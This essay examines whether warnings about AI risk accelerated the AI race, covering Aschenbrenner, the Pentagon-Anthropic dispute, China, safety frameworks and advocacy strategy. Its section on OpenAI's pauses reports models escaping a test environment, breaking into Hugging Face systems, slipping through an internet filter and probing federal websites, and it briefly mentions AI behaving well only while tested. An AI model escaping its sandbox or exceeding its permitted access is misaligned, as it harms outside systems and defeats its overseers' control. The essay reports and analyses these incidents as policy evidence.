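The best-known argument that AI's danger was a reason to race came from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. In *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), a widely read series of essays, he called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" and thought a lead of months could be decisive. He warned that the Chinese Communist Party would recognize the importance of AGI, and wanted America to build a trillion dollars' worth of computing and energy capacity. He also took the risk of losing control of AI seriously, and argued that a country with a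 comfortable lead could give up part of it to do more safety work. Once it was clearly winning, it could offer its rivals a share of the benefits if they accepted limits on building such systems themselves.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, reply that this plan depends on a lot going right. China would have to let America get far ahead without attacking, and then either accept American terms or lose a confrontation without doing more damage than America could bear. America's leaders would have to want to use their lead to improve safety, and Rendall and colleagues see little sign that the Trump administration does. An American monopoly on superintelligence might also help a dictator take power there.

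Another difficulty is that Aschenbrenner's plan works only if racing adds more time to America's lead than safety research takes, and nobody knows how long that research would take. If making superintelligence safe takes two years of extra work, a one-year lead would not be enough, and the effort to win that lead would leave less time for safety work beforehand.

In November 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. One of its members, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power. Helberg was also an adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, which sells AI to the military. The recommendation came five months after Aschenbrenner's essays and reflects a similar outlook,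 though this doesn't prove that the commissioners got it from him.

The comparison with the Manhattan Project was already years old. Altman had used it in 2015 when he proposed OpenAI. Two years later he told US intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to match it. According to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, one official concluded that this was "just being used as a sales pitch". In May 2023 the economist Samuel Hammond called in Politico for a Manhattan Project for AI safety. People who wanted to restrain AI, build it or raise money for it have all used the comparison.

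The commission can't spend money itself. The nearest thing to its proposal is probably the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched in November 2025 and also compared to the Manhattan Project. But the program is meant to use AI to speed up research at government laboratories, not to build AGI.

### Landau-Taylor's prediction

In January 2025 Landau-Taylor predicted that if activists persuaded Washington that AI was too powerful to leave to private companies, the government would develop it for military purposes rather than regulate it to a halt. He wrote that the government had done this with every powerful new technology for a century. He expected research to move from companies to the state, probably to the military, with many of the same people doing it. He thought activists had already made this mistake with entrepreneurs.

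A year later, the military was pushing to adopt AI quickly. The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, set out its new AI strategy in a memo from its secretary, Pete Hegseth. He began with Trump's policy of sustaining American dominance in AI for "human flourishing, economic competitiveness, and national security". He described military AI as "a race for the foreseeable future" and told commanders to accept that moving too slowly was riskier than "imperfect alignment", as Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine* reported. Hegseth also promised a "wartime approach to people and policies that block this progress", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

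Landau-Taylor was right that Washington would push military AI, but it doesn't seem to have done so for the reason he gave. Hegseth's mention of alignment shows that he knew of the worry that AI might not do what people want, but he told commanders to give that worry less weight. He attributed the race to the "accelerating pace of commercial AI innovation", according to GovCIO's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. The government also hasn't taken over the research. Private companies still build the most capable models, and the military mostly buys its models from them.

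### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The critics' most prominent example came a few weeks after the memo. Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon, signed in the summer of 2025, required the military to follow the company's usage policy. In January 2026 the Pentagon asked to use Claude for "all lawful purposes" instead, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic*. Anthropic asked for two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon refused. On 27 February Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label that federal rules define in terms of sabotage or spying by an adversary.

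Casey Mock, who writes the newsletter Tomorrow's Mess, blamed the people who had raised the alarm. In an essay quoted in New Savanna's *The unexpected consequences of Doomer propaganda* (2026), Mock argued that they had spent years insisting that AI was the most important technology in history and that whoever controlled it would control the future. Mock compared Hegseth to a six-year-old who is driven past a McDonald's after seeing endless commercials for it. The doomers had imagined AI escaping its makers, but apparently not what impulsive politicians who had heard that AI was "the hinge of history" would do with it.

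Marcus agreed, arguing that doomers had given AI companies free publicity and helped persuade the White House that language models were critical to the nation's survival. He wrote that governments had come to want AI so much "that they have taken it by force". He suggested more cautiously that hype explained Hegseth's aggressiveness "perhaps in part".

The officials involved gave a different reason. Hegseth demanded "full, unrestricted access to Anthropic's models" for every lawful purpose (Nguyen, 2026, *Defense secretary Pete Hegseth designates Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The Pentagon then said it would not let a supplier "insert itself into the chain of command" by restricting a critical capability (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’*). Their complaint was about who decides how the military uses its tools, and a general might object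 in the same way to a missile company that wanted to approve targets.

The government also gave up technology it supposedly wanted badly. Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and wrote, "We don't need it, we don't want it", according to Good Morning America (2026). He gave the military six months to replace Claude, and within hours OpenAI announced a deal to replace it in classified systems. Someone who thought Claude would decide the course of history would be unlikely to give it up for a competitor's product over a contract.

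Some details fit Mock's account better. People generally understood the Pentagon's threats to include using the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private production, so officials at least considered taking what Anthropic would not give. They also called Claude a critical capability, though it was already in wide use on military systems, so they could judge its value from experience. Hegseth accused Anthropic of hiding behind the "sanctimonious rhetoric" of effective altruism. He could have absorbed that movement's ideas about AI while despising it, but nothing he said suggests he did.

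Courts have disagreed about whether the government acted lawfully. In August a federal judge in California found that the designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different rule. The majority held that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might "manipulate Claude's design" so that it would not carry out some military tasks (Huamani 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). This is a fear of losing control of an AI to the company that made it.

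Mock and Marcus also assumed that AI was much weaker than the doomers claimed. If that were true, something other than AI's abilities would have to explain the Pentagon's eagerness, and hype would be a plausible explanation. But later events have undermined this assumption. By September 2026, OpenAI's agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, and several companies' models had broken into real computer systems. A military that has seen models do such things can recognize that they are useful without hearing it from a philosopher.

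The dispute also gave opponents of regulation a chance to accuse safety advocates of hypocrisy. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote that everyone who had favoured government control of AI was now against it. Wiblin (2026), a podcast host who had spent years calling for more government oversight of frontier AI, called this way of thinking "completely wrong". Oversight would limit what AI companies may do, whereas the Pentagon was trying to remove a limit that a company had set, so advocates can consistently support oversight and oppose what the Pentagon was doing. But Landau-Taylor argued that advocates don't get to choose which of the two a government does once it takes an interest in AI.

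The administration's response to Claude Mythos Preview that spring is a better example of alarm changing a government's behaviour. The White House had scrapped its predecessor's safety testing requirements, but it opposed Anthropic's plan to expand access to the model from roughly 50 companies to 120 because the model was so good at finding ways to break into software, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. It also worried that Anthropic might not have enough computing power left to serve government customers, which Anthropic denied. Officials apparently wanted fewer people to have the model and wanted to keep it for themselves. The second wish fits Mock's argument, but the immediate effect of the alarm was to slow the model's release.

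### Who gains from talk of a race?

The race narrative is the account of AI as a contest between countries that one of them must win. Transformer offers a rival explanation for why governments believe it, which is that companies and security writers promoted it and benefited from it:

- In 2018 Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead.
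- Alexandr Wang of Scale AI, which supplies data for training AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as America. Scale won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022. The day after Trump's inauguration in 2025, Wang told him in a full-page newspaper advertisement that "America Must Win the AI War."
- OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its advice on Trump's AI Action Plan, and used it to support every one of its proposals, including looser copyright rules.
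- Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund soon after publishing his essays. It invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres, and reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion.

This shows that the race narrative had wealthy supporters, many of whom were not alarmed about extinction. In an essay against safety regulation, Andreessen called Chinese dominance the single greatest risk of AI. For people like him, the race is a reason to ignore the alarm. None of this proves that the speakers were insincere, just as Anthropic's successful share sale doesn't prove that its warnings were advertising.

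Politicians have used it in the same way. David Sacks, then the White House's main AI adviser, said the success of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 proved Trump right to revoke Biden's order on AI safety. But Trump had promised during his campaign to revoke the order, and did so the day R1 came out, so Sacks was using the race to justify a decision Trump had already made. When Altman, Amodei and Musk joined calls for a slowdown in September 2026, Trump responded that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and that America was leading China, as Rendall and colleagues recount.

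This suggests that a call for restraint on AI could also backfire by provoking its opponents into talking about China, which may then convince officials who had not thought much about either subject. But Trump had been talking about American dominance in AI long before September, so that month's alarm only gave him an occasion to repeat the argument.

The people who promote the race and the people who fear AI partly overlap. Amodei warns about extinction and also argues that China could surpass America militarily if it builds powerful AI first. Open Philanthropy funded CSET and RAND, which Transformer includes among the groups that seem to have shaped Biden's policy. It also paid for a fellowship that placed AI specialists in Congress and federal agencies. Transformer discloses that the same foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, is its main funder, so its account of the safety movement's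 influence is not an outsider's attack.

The two networks gained influence under different presidents. Biden's advisers were closer to people who thought AGI might be near and wanted to keep the best chips from China. Trump's have been closer to investors who doubt that AGI is near. One of them, Sriram Krishnan, has called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". Sacks defined winning as having the world run on American technology, which is an argument for selling chips abroad. Officials who don't believe in superintelligence can therefore still believe in a race, and alarm about superintelligence can't explain why they do.

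It also isn't clear what anyone would have to do to win a race to AGI. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) argues that promises about AGI can keep attracting money and attention because they concern an indefinite future, where nobody can check them. Companies that promote the race have a similar advantage, since they can always say that the country needs to spend more.

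### Is China racing to superintelligence?

China's government has mostly described AI as a way to strengthen its economy. The AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive AI strategy, is about spreading AI through industry and coping with an ageing population, and mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. Its main economic planning agency has compared AI to steam engines, electricity and the internet. According to Transformer, the government has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which a large state programme to build AGI would need.

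Several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba, do say they want AGI, but they have far less money than their US rivals. Zhipu had raised around $2 billion, including its share sale, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. In *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*, Ó hÉigeartaigh contrasts China's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence. In other work that Rendall and colleagues quote, he concludes that US-associated actors "almost entirely constructed and promoted" the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence.

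This evidence is limited because a government racing in secret would have much the same public plans as one that wasn't racing. Rendall and colleagues say only that China isn't obviously talking or behaving in public as if it were trying to beat America to superintelligence. They also say they don't yet see the secrecy that surrounded the development of nuclear weapons.

There are signs that China's position is shifting. Alibaba's chief executive has made AGI the company's primary objective, and NBC News reported in October 2025 that people in China had started to talk about superintelligence. The national Five-Year Plan released in March 2026 promises to "explore development paths" for general AI. This goes further than the AI+ Initiative, but the wording is cautious and commits the government to no particular method or date. In autumn 2026, Rendall and colleagues still concluded that China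 "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence".

They worry that China may begin to race because Americans insist that it already is. Samm Sacks, who studies Chinese technology policy at the think tank New America, saw a small example in Shanghai in the summer of 2025. Trump's AI Action Plan came out during a conference there and opened with the claim that America was in a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant complained that this made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety measures. Fear of a race could thus weaken restraint in a country whose leaders had never planned to join one, though we can't tell from one participant's remark how often this happens.

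America's behaviour has been inconsistent. The government has loosened its controls on chip exports several times and allowed Nvidia to ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. It would be unlikely to let a rival buy good chips if it firmly believed that the first country to reach superintelligence would rule the world. According to Transformer, David Sacks has argued that it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have a reason to make its own.

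## Would silence have been slower, and did the warnings also slow anything down?

Companies would very probably have raced even if nobody had warned about AI, because most of what they needed came from people who were not sounding an alarm. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models. That year a group at the Chinese company Baidu also showed that a neural network's errors fall predictably as its training data grows. By the autumn of 2022 Google, Meta and DeepMind had all built chatbots, and a startup called Character.AI had opened one to the public. Once any chatbot succeeded, profit was reason enough for other companies to follow. One commenter on *The Toxoplasma of AGI Doom and Capabilities?* thought market forces would eventually produce AGI if it was possible.

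This is a good argument that the race would have come, but it doesn't establish when. It also relies partly on OpenAI's own work as evidence that AI would have advanced without OpenAI. The best-known results on scaling, which showed how language models improve with size, data and computing power, appeared in a January 2020 paper by OpenAI researchers, including Amodei. OpenAI then demonstrated this improvement with GPT-3.

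Google's record can support either side. It announced Meena in January 2020 and opened Bard in March 2023, so for more than three years it had chatbots that most people could not use, and without a rival it might have waited longer. But in August 2022 it began letting small groups try its LaMDA model through an app, which fits Pichai's later guess that ChatGPT beat Google's launch by only a few months.

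Pichai's estimate is based on his knowledge of Google's plans, and it covers only the launch of a chatbot. Estimates of the effect of OpenAI's existence are much vaguer. One of the same commenters thought OpenAI's actions had sped up AI and another doubted that its work was pivotal, but neither estimated the effect in months.

### What a few months are worth

Hyperscaler capex has risen by about 72% a year since 2023, so a short delay would have made spending much lower at any given date. The table shows roughly what the companies would be spending in 2026 if the whole surge had started later and grown at the same rate.

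| Delay | Capex in 2026 | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| None | $777 billion | |
| 3 months | $678 billion | −13% |
| 6 months | $592 billion | −24% |
| 12 months | $452 billion | −42% |

So two people who agree that ChatGPT moved the race forward by six months can call the effect enormous or trivial, depending on whether they are thinking of the $185 billion or of the date when AI reaches some level of ability.

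These figures are probably too high. Some of the spending has nothing to do with AI, and companies that started later would have had better and cheaper chips, so they might have partly caught up.

If the surge would have come later without OpenAI, only part of that delay can be attributed to the warnings, because OpenAI might have existed without them. If there was a 50% chance that OpenAI would not have existed without the early warnings, and OpenAI brought the surge forward by a year, the warnings sped things up by six months on average. With a 20% chance and a gain of six months, they sped things up by about five weeks. These inputs are invented, but the founding histories don't rule out either pair.

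### Chatbots held back in 2022

Google held back its chatbots mainly for commercial reasons. In December 2022 Jeff Dean, then its head of AI research, told staff that wrong answers could damage Google's reputation much more than a startup's, so it had to move more conservatively. Its caution also helped create a competitor. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, two of the researchers behind the chatbots, left in 2021 after Google would not release their work, and founded Character.AI.

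Anthropic is the better example of alarm slowing something down. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. In March 2023, the company said the delay was part of a policy of not speeding up AI progress, and that it had begun to offer Claude because publicly available models had nearly caught up.

If Anthropic had released Claude that summer, the public race might have started several months earlier. Pichai estimated that ChatGPT brought Google's chatbot forward by about the same amount of time. This comparison gives Anthropic slightly too much credit, since the account is its own and a chatbot from a little-known company might have attracted little notice. Anthropic's restraint also ended once a competitor had released a similar product, so it delayed the race without making it less intense.

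### Safety rules and the laws behind them

The warnings of 2023 had a more lasting effect on companies' rules for themselves. Before the Bletchley summit, the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* asked companies to set risk thresholds in advance, state the precautions each would require, and be prepared to pause development or release if those precautions were missing. OpenAI announced work on such a policy in an October 2023 update for the summit and published it that December. Several other companies have written similar policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI-testing nonprofit METR, lists conditions for halting development among the features these policies share.

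Most such rules apply to releasing a model, but the current version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the "Critical" level of a dangerous ability, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. This gives OpenAI a reason to slow training as well as releases.

Legislators have asked for less. California's SB 1047 would have more or less required AI companies to file yearly safety reports, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. Its successor, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. According to TensorFeed, it covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk.

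This law is about catastrophe, so people worried about AI catastrophe clearly influenced it. It seems unlikely to slow anyone much, because a company can publish its framework and train as fast as before. Gan's model gives a similar result for safety audits with no limit on speed. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a document showing how it meets the Californian law and the European Union's code of practice. It described its own *Preparedness Framework* as going beyond what the law requires, and the company's rule was the one that applied that summer.

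### OpenAI's pauses

In July 2026 OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI immediately stopped running its most advanced models on research tasks that let them execute code or use tools with access to the internet.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model it was still testing, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI uses that label for a model that can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal. OpenAI said it would slow work on Astra until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

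Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the models it meant to release next. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The new security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

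The next halt followed another incident on 20 September, when an agent in a search exercise that should have kept it on a stored copy of the web found a gap in the filter and reached a public chatbot. *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (IANS, 2026) reports that OpenAI stopped that run and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, because its safety argument had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet. OpenAI decided to pause on 25 September, within hours of disclosing that its agents had also behaved unexpectedly on federal websites (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). The pause ended on 1 October, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out the controls that followed.

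Incidents and a test result set off all these slowdowns. The older warnings helped produce the rule for how OpenAI should respond to the test result. OpenAI might have written such a rule without them, but it drafted this one for a summit that the British government called because of the alarm. This is the clearest case of a public warning leading to slower work at a frontier AI company, and the slowdown came more than three years after the warning.

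Warnings alone were not enough. Anthropic had heard the same warnings as OpenAI, and its models had also broken into outside systems during tests. Yet a few days before OpenAI announced its August measures, Anthropic said its safeguards made a pause unnecessary. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) observed that both companies were taking precautions and "neither is stopping".

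Alarm among employees may have added to the pressure for a pause. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left if there had been no pause. Several senior safety staff, including Joshua Achiam, had already left.

*Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* (Wimbish and Dayen, 2026) suggested that the real reason for a slowdown could be how fast OpenAI and Anthropic were spending their investors' money. A company short of cash might want a respectable reason to train less. But OpenAI was preparing to sell shares, and *Will Anthropic slow down?* (Heath, 2026) argued that the same announcement from a listed company would have caused a strong reaction in its share price. The incidents are also well documented, and they explain the dates better than OpenAI's finances do.

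OpenAI has not said how much later its next models will arrive, but we can put rough limits on some of the delays. The two pauses lasted about 20 days in total, and some work continued during both. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it watches. At the growth rate Epoch AI estimates, computing capacity grows by 20% in about ten weeks, so even if the monitoring applied to everything OpenAI does, it would cause a one-time delay of about ten weeks. The postponed training run could cause a longer delay, depending on how long it is postponed.

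Any such delay is hard to see from outside. OpenAI published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem on 8 September, between the two pauses, and a later version of Astra was publicly available by the end of the year. A slowdown at one company also slows the field less than it slows that company, because its rivals can keep working.

Altman expected the restraint to last. He told Axios (*Sam Altman's sobering siren*, 2026) that from then on, progress on alignment and safety would determine how fast companies like his moved. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. If OpenAI follows that rule, it could eventually be slowed by much more than a few weeks.

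### Congress after the September alarm

Coxon's resignation got a quicker political response than any earlier warning. Within three days, dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats but also a few Republicans, had called for urgent action, according to *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026). *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (The News International, 2026) reported that three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate had come to support the same bill.

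Their proposals varied a great deal:

- Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar planned a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence.
- Representative Ted Lieu promoted his existing bipartisan bill, which would make developers build in a "kill switch" that a person can use to shut an AI system down.
- Senator Ruben Gallego wanted a bipartisan select committee on AI.
- Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, asked for careful policymaking and wrote that "we need AI to flourish".

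Reuters' *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026) also linked the lawmakers' demands directly to the researchers' warnings, so there is little doubt about the cause. Few of these politicians responded by asking for faster development, contrary to what the critics' theory would predict.

None of the proposals to restrain AI development had become law by early December. The House had had four working days left before the November election, and its Republican leaders had planned only a narrow bill about data centres. One senior Democrat told Solender that Coxon was wrong and that people who make extreme predictions usually lose credibility. Many Democrats had talked about acting in 2027 if they won a majority, and they won both houses.

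Trump did not change course. In late September he agreed with Xi Jinping, China's leader, to share information about AI dangers, but told reporters that America would not be "putting on brakes".

Local opposition to data centres has had a more visible effect on construction. In the first quarter of 2026 it blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion, according to Data Center Watch figures that Lichtenberg cites. Over the summer the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, who had welcomed the industry, moved to pause or restrict new building. These opponents seem to worry more about electricity prices than about extinction, and their campaign was well under way before Coxon resigned.

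### Whom to warn, and what to ask for

People warning about AI can try to choose words and audiences that make their warnings less likely to backfire. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, gave advice on this in an essay on his blog, Cold Takes.

Karnofsky described how a warning can backfire. Suppose you want to persuade a friend that AI could soon be extremely powerful and that building it too quickly would be dangerous. The friend has no reason to care about the danger until they believe AI could be that powerful, so you start there. That part is also easier to understand. Your friend ends up convinced only that AI could soon be powerful, and rushes to make sure that people they like build it first. Karnofsky wrote that he had seen this happen in several significant cases but gave no examples, so readers can't check them. He expected people in government to be especially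 prone to it, because they are used to worrying about other countries getting ahead.

Karnofsky therefore advised against telling people only that AI will be a huge deal soon, or that it is dangerous in some unspecified way. He preferred to explain how an AI could turn on the people who built it, since that gives listeners less reason to want to be first. He also wanted people to hear that an AI might behave well only while being tested, and that developers should have to show a system is safe before deploying it. In the contest model, a bare claim about AI's importance raises only the value of the prize, while the messages he preferred also raise the expected harm to whoever wins.

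He had tried to follow similar rules in his own earlier essays. He called them *The Most Important Century* partly because he expected a time frame that long to be less exciting to the people he worried about. He discussed AI with bad goals before how soon powerful AI might arrive, and he accepted podcast invitations but didn't seek them out. He didn't claim to have got every trade-off right.

Jan Kulveit, a Czech AI safety researcher, was even more cautious. In *Talking publicly about AI risk*, he wrote that the idea of AI doom and the race to build AGI partly sustain each other, a line that inspired the *Toxoplasma* post. Kulveit gave interviews mainly in Czech, which limited the good he could do but also made it hard for a misunderstanding to spread abroad. He turned down most requests, and when he did speak, he tried to explain more than to campaign. He talked about people losing control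 of the future instead of telling parents that their children would die, and compared people in that position to a herd of cows whose fate depends on a farmer.

Kulveit also thought that ChatGPT and GPT-4 had probably spread more worry about AI than all the earlier efforts of safety advocates. If so, careful wording can change only part of what the public hears. One reader disagreed with him about the loop between doom and racing, and expected talk of doom to attract many more people who wanted to slow AI down than people who wanted to build it.

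The media tend to reward less careful warnings. Drew Spartz makes videos about AI safety, and one of them failed until he replaced "blackmail" in its title with "murder", after which it got 10 million views, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. Coxon's posts were the kind of sudden viral success that Karnofsky advised most people not to aim for, yet they moved more politicians in three days than years of careful essays had.

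For about a decade, the main strategy was to warn only experts. Wealthy donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars urging elite institutions to take extinction risk seriously, the Inquirer reported, and this created a supply of people who went to work in AI companies, universities, think tanks and government. But experts and rich technologists are also the people most able to build AI, and Musk, Altman and Tallinn were among those who heard the warnings. Many of the officials and company staff who later wrote the safety rules heard them too, so this strategy probably did the most to speed AI up and also produced some of the most concrete restraint.

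Most people can't train a frontier model, but they can vote, refuse to buy a product or oppose a data centre, all of which tend to slow AI down. However, some will become founders or researchers, and a public campaign also provokes opponents. Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy told the Inquirer that money from both camps had polarised the field, so that policymakers now either embrace AI safety or push back against it, as the Trump administration has.

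A public warning can also include a call for a specific restraint. That gives frightened listeners something to do besides build AI, and a rule covering every company would slow even those that expect disaster whatever they do. But a clear demand is not enough, since no company agreed to the specific request in the pause letter.

Nate Soares argued in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* that advocates had hurt their own case by being too timid. He had advised the people drafting SB 1047 to say much more plainly that AI could cause extinction, and to ask for strong rules. The California legislature weakened the bill and it still failed. A friend of his who had helped write it concluded that it had been slightly too controversial. Soares drew the opposite lesson, and pointed to politicians such as Senator Ted Cruz, who objected that regulation would put America behind China. Politicians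 who have never heard a convincing account of the danger will naturally see only the drawbacks of regulation.

Cruz called the risk "scary as hell" within about two days of Coxon's posts. This is only one senator's remark rather than a vote, but it is the change Soares would have predicted from a blunter warning.

### Early silence and present silence

Some readers of the *Toxoplasma* post rejected the idea that people should have kept quiet. One asked what anyone is supposed to do if talking about a danger makes others want to build it. Without the warnings, this reader argued, companies would still build AI, perhaps a little more slowly, and nobody would be ready for it. Another compared blaming the people who warned about AI to blaming Einstein's 1905 paper on relativity for Hiroshima.

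Karnofsky accepted that a world without warnings might have had more time before dangerous AI arrived. But it would also have had almost nobody working on the danger, and he thought that "on balance this seems worse". His view depends on the value of the extra time, which would be small if no one used it to prepare. The time would matter more if useful safety research has to wait for capable models to study, because then a researcher who started in 2005 could not have done much with the head start.

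This trade-off was real in the 2000s and early 2010s, when much of the attention AGI got came from a handful of writers, conferences and donors. People can reasonably think that silence would have been better then without recommending it now.

Once ChatGPT was famous, silence could do much less to slow AI development, because founders and investors no longer needed warnings to learn that AI was valuable. It would do even less today, when the hyperscalers are spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year and governments already have AI strategies.

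People worried about AI also could not arrange a general silence even if they wanted to, because companies would keep advertising their products and politicians would keep talking about China. One of the commenters considered having worried people call AI useless hype to discourage investors, but thought nobody would believe it for long.

Silence inside AI companies also does more harm than it used to. In 2010 an outsider could read the same papers as Yudkowsky and judge the argument, but in 2026 much of the important evidence comes from unreleased models. OpenAI's staff, for example, knew about the gap in its internet filter before anyone else could. A researcher who keeps quiet about such a problem does almost nothing to make AI less attractive to investors, and may leave regulators with no way to learn of it.
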